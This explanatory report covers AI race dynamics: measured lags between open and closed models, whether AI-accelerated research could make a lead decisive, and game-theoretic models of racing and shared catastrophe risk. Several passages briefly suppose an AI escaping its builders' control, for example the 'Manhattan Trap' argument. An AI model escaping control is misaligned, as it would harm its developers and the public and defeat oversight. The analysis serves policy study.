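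AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may fail for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill.

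A follower may also offer a similar ability at a lower price. One long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model and about $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $1.19 but did not get as far.

More recent figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026, on a test of furniture assembly from photos, and six to seven months in October, in cyber capabilities. The October figure is for GLM-5.3, a newer model, and comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. But AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large gains.

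The lead also passes between companies, and being first with a new kind of model has not kept any of them ahead for long. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a test of machine-learning tasks. Two Anthropic models clearly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 in March and June 2024, and then OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than both in September. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open model of the same type as o1-preview appeared only four months after o1-preview.

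### What these measurements miss

A follower that lags by four months has reached the level the leader was at four months ago, but it may take more or less than four months to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls the first interval the backward-looking gap and the second the forward-looking gap, and notes that the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on each side's future compute and talent. The two gaps are equal only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to get from the follower's current level to the leader's.

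The backward-looking gap also depends on when someone measures it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score. The best closed model by then scored 60. If no better open model had appeared for the next three months, the lag would have grown to 6.4 months. Measuring only on the days followers release models therefore makes them look closer than they usually are.

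A company may also use a model internally before releasing it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart of OpenAI researchers' daily spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. He says the median researcher's spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, with a steep rise from late July. He guesses that the steep rise began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI used the model for weeks while no outsider could measure it. Followers may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the public one.

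A company that matches a rival's model may still lack the compute to run its own on a large scale. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times the compute, that company can run ten times as many copies, or far more experiments.

The same lead can look small or large depending on what is measured. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key tests. Amodei could still be right, because a model can do well on general tests and be weaker at hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly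 less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A leader could pull away if its AI helped it build better AI faster than others could copy the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to using agents that write entire files. In September 2026 Anthropic said its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure's reliability depends on how accurate those ratings are.

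AI can do more of the work without making progress faster. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested six AI models on a task based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. The AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already improved 33-fold, so few easy gains remained.

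Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up with no more researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, how fast training efficiency improves depends on the efficiency already achieved and on how capable AI is. Past improvements can make the next one easier or harder to find, usually harder. But they also make AI more capable, which helps researchers find more.

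Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. Past ideas alone then raise the pace of improvement by, say, 0.3%. The extra efficiency also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the pace of improvement by 1%, which adds another 0.5%, for a total of 0.8%. Because the pace of improvement has grown by less than efficiency has, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls. For that rate to rise by itself, the total has to be more than 1%.

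This threshold also matters for the gap between two companies. If they have the same staff and chips, the leader grows faster in percentage terms only if the total is above 1%. Below 1%, the follower slowly catches up even without copying. If followers do copy, the feedback has to be even stronger for the lead to grow. A leader with more staff or chips can pull ahead without any such feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capability index to estimate how much AI progress speeds up AI research. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on what AI engineers report, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

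If each point of lead raises research productivity by 9%, a lead of 8 points would make the leader's research about twice as productive. This advantage applies only to models that the follower cannot use. A follower whose engineers can buy access to the leader's latest model gets much of the same help.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation behind the estimate very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure about the extent to which more capable AI would speed up improvements in training.

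An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it free would cut the total by only 50%, and any further savings would have to come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts", and they list shortages of data, chips and human judgement as other possible limits. AI might also become much better at improving its own training without becoming much more useful for other work, in which case a growing research lead would bring little economic power.

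### RAND's model of a lasting lead

A leader that sells more AI can also learn from how people use it and spend the income on more chips. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models these effects together with feedback from AI research. He asks when a temporary lead becomes a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that keeps growing and that the follower can no longer reverse in time to restore the balance.

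The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three main gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more work the leader gets done by using AI. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. Sytsma measures the gaps on a logarithmic scale, so effects that multiply can be added. If investment responds quickly and capital costs the same in both economies, the income gap is x + z. For instance, a leader with technology twice as good and three times as much effective labour has six times the follower's income.

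The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years. Once it has gone, in the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the technology gap x changes each year by −px + bz and the deployment gap z by rx − qz.

Here p is the rate at which the technology gap closes by itself, like c − f in the model at the start of this section, and q is the same rate for the deployment gap. The other two numbers connect the gaps. b is how much wider use improves the leader's technology, and r is how much improvements in the technology increase its use.

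Both gaps close over time if p + q is positive and pq is greater than br. The second condition requires the forces that close the gaps to be stronger than the loop in which better AI leads to wider use, which in turn improves the AI. If the loop is strong enough, the leader can therefore have a lasting advantage even if its technology leaks to the follower. If p is negative, because the leader's AI speeds up its research faster than the follower can copy, the gaps grow for all values that Sytsma considers.

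The table applies this test to his four examples.

| Example | p | q | b | r | pq | br | With plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress hits a wall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.005 | Gaps close |
| Wide use improves AI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 | Gaps grow |
| AI research feeds itself | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | Gaps grow |
| Stable gap | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.08 | Gaps grow |

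The last example is stable only because hardware is scarce. The leader would like to use more AI but doesn't have the chips, so the hardware gap limits the deployment gap. The main condition for the gaps to close is then p(w − m) > bm, where w is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself and m is how strongly extra income leads to extra hardware. With Sytsma's values of 0.15 for w and 0.05 for m, the two sides are 0.015 and 0.01, so the gaps close, but they would take about 30 years to halve. If m were 0.1, they would grow. Scarce chips hold the leader back at first, but can protect its lead if it spends enough of its extra income on them.

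### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He used four lengths of head start, with both fast and slow investment, and followed each run for 20 years. The gap was on course to close in about 21% of runs. In 28% it was growing, but the leader's income was still less than 100 times the follower's after 20 years. In the other 51%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

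A longer initial advantage made the gap larger but hardly affected whether it grew. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% after a three-month advantage to 62% after a two-year advantage, while the share that converged stayed between 20% and 22%. This is because the forces in the equations grow in proportion to the gaps, so whenever a large gap would keep growing, a small one would too.

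These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for p, so they are not the real-world chances of each outcome, and he does not present them as a forecast. He drew p evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so it was negative in about five runs out of eight, and the gaps had to grow in all of those. To get the lower limit for p, he assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would improve technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's gain would survive copying. He chose the last two figures for simplicity. With a narrower range, the gaps would have closed in many more runs.

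Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a negative p. Almost all the others got there because the leader spent its extra income on hardware, and they usually took longer. So in this model, extreme dominance depends mainly on AI speeding up AI research faster than rivals can copy the leader's advances. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback is still too weak to keep accelerating on its own.

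Sytsma then tested two policies that the follower adopts when the leader's income reaches five times its own. Denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, and containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how many of the 100-fold gaps each policy prevented within the 20 years.

| Policy | When p was negative | When p was positive |
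|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Earlier action worked better. When p was negative, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it started early, but this share fell quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. His results support this better for a lead driven by AI research than for one driven by hardware spending. When hardware spending drove the lead, a short delay made little difference to strong denial, while going from weak to strong denial tripled its success, though that comparison rests on only about 80 runs. Both policies also work only if a country that is already far behind can cut off the leader's supplies or markets.

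The model also makes the strong assumptions that AI can replace human workers in every task, that the strength of each effect never changes, and that the follower does not try harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if the follower did try harder, some leads that grow forever in the model would instead stop at a very large gap. He also assumes that AI stays under its operators' control and that nobody misuses it, so a leader that hurries can gain an advantage but can never cause a disaster that harms both sides.

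### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let one side achieve "complete world domination". Sytsma's economic advantage is weaker, because a country could be 100 times richer than its rival and still be unable to force it to do anything, especially if the rival had nuclear weapons.

Sceptics argue that when progress is gradual, rivals copy technology too quickly for any lead to become decisive. Sytsma cites two writers who disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that gradual progress could still produce a decisive advantage, and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that one country could dominate others simply by growing faster.

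Part of the dispute is about how much a lead of a few months matters. If followers stay four months behind but AI makes research ten times as fast, those four months contain as much progress as 40 months did before, so the gap in capability is ten times as large.

The sceptics can reply that the follower's AI would speed up copying too. If it also made catching up ten times as fast, the follower would be only 12 days behind, and the gap in capability would be the same as before. How much AI shortens the delay depends on what slows the follower down. AI could help the follower study published research or train on a rival's outputs, but the follower would still have to wait for new chips.

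The leader also needs time to turn better AI into power. According to the figures Sytsma uses, a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build, and a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years. A company that is four months ahead when it starts building could easily lose its lead before it finishes. A lead of a few months would have to grow during construction to produce a decisive industrial advantage.

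Cyberattacks are a more plausible way to use a short lead, because they need no new factories and followers are further behind at them. But the leader would have to find weaknesses, attack and prevent retaliation before the follower caught up. A rival whose older weapons still work can survive being behind for a while, as with the hydrogen bomb.

A lag of four to seven months therefore looks too short to be decisive at today's pace, but this could change without much warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strong the feedback in AI research is with how quickly further progress gets harder. It finds that improvements can start to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without such amplification. Outsiders who watch only the scores of released models could miss the change. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies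 to publish more direct evidence, such as how fast their training is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

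## How a danger shared by both sides changes the value of being first

In Sytsma's model, a leader that hurries can only gain. But a company or state that rushes to build very capable AI might lose control of it, or build something that terrorists can misuse, and the harm could reach its rivals too. If both sides share the danger, coming first is not always better than coming second.

Suppose a side values winning the race safely at 100, losing it to a careful rival at 60, and a disaster at 0. If it can win only by taking a 50% chance of disaster, taking that chance is worth 50 on average, so it should let its rival win. If losing were worth only 20, it should take the chance. The choice therefore depends on how bad it is to lose as well as how likely a disaster is.

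### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

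Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. If μ is small, the team that takes the most risk usually wins.

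Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, that happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. The two are equal when

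s = μ/(en),

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

With two teams, enmity (e) at 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. With five teams and enmity back at 1, safety falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

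Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that companies hurry more when they have more competitors, but for a different reason. In Gan's model, AI companies choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. If one of three companies speeds up, it adds only a third as much danger as all three speeding up together, but it keeps the full benefit of arriving earlier. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe with three companies, which implies 53% with two and 81% with four in the model. If each new company instead brings its own danger, each company may slow down, but the total danger still rises in Gan's examples.

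### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams have room to be careful, while weak ones skimp on safety. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone knows everything, the stronger team only has to make sure that the weaker one prefers to lose. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can draw level by choosing safety s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.25 chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster.

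The table gives the overall chance of disaster for two teams with e = 1.

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 23% |

When μ is 2, teams that know nothing choose full safety, because a small cut in safety is unlikely to change who wins. If they discover that they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut would decide the race, and they undercut one another until almost no safety is left. If they discover a large gap, the leader can't be any safer than it already was. Information can therefore only reduce safety in this case.

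This does not mean rivals should keep their progress secret. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability, but 42% when each also knows the others'. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) vary how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. They find that a race is less dangerous when states know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, except when small leads are highly decisive. In real races, luck and later mistakes also affect who wins, so Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information probably applies less widely than their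 results on enmity.

### Two countries that both accelerate

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study a simpler choice. Two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Without knowing what the other will do, each country decides whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk.

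The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both move at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared danger.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10. A country that accelerates alone has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74. The first number in each cell is country 1's payoff.

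| | Country 2 stays at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 stays at baseline** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If country 2 stays at baseline, country 1 gets 74 by accelerating and 60 by staying at baseline. If country 2 accelerates, country 1 gets 50 by accelerating and 26 by staying at baseline. Country 2 has the same incentives, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if neither had accelerated.

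Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here. Against a rival that stays at baseline, a country that accelerates also brings the cost c on itself. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If one country is accelerating, both suffer the shared loss c whatever the other does. The other country therefore does better by accelerating too, however large c is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds, in a model of timing, that the shared loss cancels out of each side's decision.

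If c rises to 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 54, less than the 60 it gets if both stay at baseline. Neither now wants to accelerate first. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by doing the same and 6 by holding back, so both accelerating is also stable. A country should stay at baseline only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will. (In general, it has to be at least as sure as the gain divided by the cost, which is 24/30 here.)

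In this example, winning a reckless race would still be worth 70 and losing a safe one only 20. The countries can nevertheless prefer to hold back, because accelerating raises the chance of winning by only 30 percentage points.

If the loser can easily copy the winner, the loser's payoff, B, is higher and each side has less reason to accelerate. When B is 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating falls from 24 to 6, and a shared loss of 10 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. How long a lead lasts therefore affects how much danger each side will accept to get it.

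The finding that no cost is high enough to stop a country from following a reckless rival rests on the strong assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If the second country instead raises the shared cost from 30 to 60, each country gets 0 when both accelerate, while a country that holds back when its rival accelerates gets 6. Staying at baseline is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that could change their results.

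Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would be a "trust dilemma". They mean that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, as in the example where c is 30. They argue that the main reason to race, a decisive military advantage, is also a reason for fear. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. A rival that expected to lose might also attack the data centres before the work was finished.

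This is a good reason to think the danger grows with the prize. But if the gain from racing and the shared danger both doubled, the game would stay the same. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires that the danger be larger than the gain and that states agree it is.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Armstrong and colleagues let one team be stronger than another, but never treat a disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory. Abraham and colleagues allow for a greater danger but make the two countries equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, combines unequal states with a disaster that can be far worse than defeat.

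In this model, each of two states chooses to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Racing gives a state a better chance of winning, but also a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. Pausing means taking every precaution, and a state that pauses can still win, so the choice is closer to one between careful and hasty development than to one between banning development and allowing it.

Four numbers describe the contest. The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, when it gets nothing. The cost of lost control, C, compares a disaster with a safe win, which is worth 1. The uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker side wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

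1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the two states are level, each has a 50% chance. If Δ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the leader's chance is 88%.

The table shows which pairs of choices are stable by Roussel and colleagues' formulas when σ is 0.1 and the winner takes everything.

| Cost of lost control, C | States level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
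| 2.5 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome "Preemption" when both states race and "Safe Harmony" when both pause. They call the case where either outcome is possible "Trust", because each state will pause only if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

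Subversion arises because the two states have different amounts to gain from the same danger. Suppose the follower is racing and a disaster is 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2.5). If the leader races too, it has a 75% chance of winning safely, and the chance of disaster is 15%. If it pauses, its chance of winning safely falls to 62%, but the chance of disaster falls to about 6%, because only a win by the follower can then cause one. Pausing is the better choice because the drop of about 9 percentage points in the chance of disaster, multiplied by 2.5, outweighs the drop of about 13 points in the chance of a safe win.

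Like the trailing boat in a yacht race, the follower is likely to lose if nothing changes. It would win only 12% of the time if it paused as well. Racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of a safe win to 32% but creates the 6% chance of disaster. The follower accepts that risk for a 20-point gain in its chance of winning, so it races.

In this example, the leader pauses once C is above about 1.4, but the follower pauses only above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's caution reduces the danger but can't remove it. If the lead were larger, at 0.6, the follower would still race but would win only about 1% of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 0.2%.

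### When the side behind takes more risk

A follower's willingness to gamble also depends on whether the gamble could work. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, the follower cuts corners to try to win.

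A rough calculation with Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs shows why both conditions matter. The payoffs are 1 for winning, 1 − e for losing safely and 0 for a disaster, where e is enmity. In this example, the leader will win safely if the follower waits. If the follower deploys an unready system now, it has a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader still wins. Compared with waiting, the follower gains e if it wins and loses 1 − e in a disaster, so deploying is worthwhile if 0.2e > 0.1(1 − e), which means enmity above 1/3. If the follower were less capable and had only a 5% chance of winning, enmity would have to be above 2/3.

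A follower that catches up has a fair chance of winning without such a gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore finds that the shared danger falls when a hostile and capable follower catches up, but rises when a less hostile or less capable one does.

This partly conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a larger known gap is always safer. In that paper's model, a follower that knows it is too far behind gains nothing by taking more risk, because a lower score never wins. Holding a rival back is therefore safest if it leaves the rival with no realistic chance. If the rival still has a small chance and fears defeat, holding it back could make it more reckless.

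*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that making a dangerous technology safer can backfire. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so nobody deploys it. Researchers cut the figure to 15%, and a state then decides the risk is worth taking and deploys it. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 15%. If the state would have deployed the system anyway, the same research would have halved that chance.

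### How much depends on assumed numbers

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one set of results from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the model depends on how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, which these surveys did not measure. The model also treats pausing as perfectly safe.

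In the model, the 15% affects the danger and also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. For two level states with the W and σ from the table, the stable outcomes change as follows.

| Risk from racing | Both pausing becomes stable when C is above | Both racing stops being stable when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

When a higher risk comes from cutting more corners, an agreement to pause is easier to keep, but a race that both sides expect is harder to stop, because cutting more corners also gives a bigger advantage over a careful rival. If better evidence showed that racing was more dangerous but not faster, it would be easier both to keep the agreement and to stop the race.

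Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and find that more of it makes pausing easier. But in their formulas one of the states always wins, so the finding is about how much luck affects who wins. It doesn't show what states would do if they thought it possible that nobody would succeed.

They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes that followed the UK's 2023 AI summit. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not whether governments fear a disaster enough to pass the model's thresholds. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, does not limit how fast they develop AI.

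Gan's own figures also depend on the starting assumptions. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates the writing of machine-learning code to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A rule binding all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition to produce that speed. The model can show how competition might lead to such a race, but not how likely one is.

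The direction of some effects is more reliable than their size. Whatever the exact numbers, making defeat less harmful reduces the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model and makes restraint easier in the models of Abraham and Roussel. Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, a problem of trust or a follower that would race even if the leader did not depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

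A state may increase the risk by racing even if it doesn't deliberately lower its safety standards. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so researchers know less when the next level arrives. Gan's model includes this effect, and at the rate it assumes, an extra year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

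### States and companies are not single actors

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their countries develop AGI. In practice, companies make many of these decisions, and they also race against one another. A country can be far ahead of its foreign rival while two of its own companies are almost level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, the leader's safety level is its lead over the nearest rival divided by the enmity between them. If the two companies are 0.1 apart and enmity between them is 0.5, the leading company chooses a safety level of only 0.2, however far behind the foreign rival is. If enmity is 0.1, it can choose full safety.

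A company may also weigh the harm from a disaster differently than its country does. Suppose a disaster would bankrupt the company and harm its country five times as much as a safe win would benefit it. The owners can lose only what they invested, so C may be close to zero for them, and they would race in cases where the country would want to pause. They would give the harm more weight if they expected the disaster to hurt them personally.

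Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also faces domestic rivals in a presidential election every four years, which may lead it to favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. Officials may also come to see defeat as unacceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might then tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control.

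Even people who want to be careful can disagree about what is safe. Suppose five companies each assess a system that is too dangerous to deploy, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one deploys it is 41%. Modeling the five as one careful actor would give a chance of only 10%.

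## Why each side would rather stop second

Two companies may both want to stop developing a dangerous technology and still carry on, because each wants the other to stop first. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

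*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. It models two companies that watch each other over time and each decide when to stop, whereas most of the models in the previous section let each side choose once.

### When a company stops for good

Both companies start level and advance at the same speed until they stop. A company that has stopped can't restart, but keeps earning money from what it has already built. Its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both companies' profits forever. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced of the two companies' technologies, and it disappears once both have stopped.

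Suppose a company's rival has already stopped. If the company stops too, it earns a yearly profit of π forever, which is worth π/r today at an interest rate of r. Suppose it instead carries on for a short time, dt, and then stops. What it earns in that time just makes up for the interest it loses by waiting. Its progress raises all later profit by a proportion a × dt, where a is the yearly rate of growth. But there is also a chance of λ × dt that a disaster destroys everything, where λ is the yearly disaster rate. The net gain is

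(π/r)(a − λ)dt.

So the company should carry on while a is greater than λ and stop when the two are equal. The interest rate doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose a year of a company's own progress raises its profit by 20%, and a year of its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. (These are continuous rates, so profit is e^(0.2 × own years − 0.1 × rival's years), starting from 1.) Suppose also that the disaster rate after t years of development is 0.05t, or 5% a year after one year and 10% a year after two. Under the rule, each company stops when the disaster rate reaches 0.2, which is after four years. The disaster rate summed over those four years is 0.4, so the chance that a disaster has happened by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

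If the two companies decided jointly, they would count the harm that each does to the other. A year of progress by both raises each company's profit by only 10%, so they would stop when 0.05t reaches 0.1, in year 2. The chance of disaster would be about 10%.

The table shows what each company can expect to earn per year after both have stopped, counting a disaster as zero.

| When they stop | Chance of disaster | A expects | B expects |
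|---|---|---|---|
| Both in year 2 | 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| A in year 2, B in year 4 | 33% | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| Both in year 4 | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both sides would be better off if they both stopped in year 2 rather than year 4. Four years of racing leave their expected profit exactly where it started, because the danger cancels out the growth. But if A stops in year 2, B gains by carrying on, so A gives up profit without making anyone safer.

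This changes in year 4. If A stops then, B sees it and stops too, because B would now lose more from further progress than it would gain. Either company can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither wants it to continue. With perfect observation, both stop in year 4 in every equilibrium.

Stopping early can shorten the race if progress is worth less to a company that is already far ahead. Suppose companies A and B divide a market according to how good their technology is. If A stops early, B soon has most of the market and gains less by going further, so it stops sooner than it would have against a closer rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in general, development ends between the point where a monopolist would stop and the point where a company would stop if its equally advanced rival made no further progress.

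Competition for market share can raise that upper limit considerably. In one example, the limit is about 1.0 years if the companies always share the market equally and about 3.5 years if their shares depend strongly on who is ahead, although the technology is equally dangerous in both cases.

### Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped

So far we have assumed that each company sees at once when the other stops. If the news takes time to arrive, then during this detection lag the rival of the company that stopped first keeps improving and takes its customers, and the danger continues. A company that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

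Suppose the disaster rate has reached 30% a year and stays there. Profits respond to progress as before, and the interest rate is 15%. (The formulas only work if the interest rate is above 10%, because profits grow that fast when both companies race.) Each company would now like to stop if the other does. The table shows how much each course of action is worth to a company, in multiples of its current yearly profit.

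| Average detection lag | Both race forever | Stop first | Stop second | Both stop now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 1 month | 2.9 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

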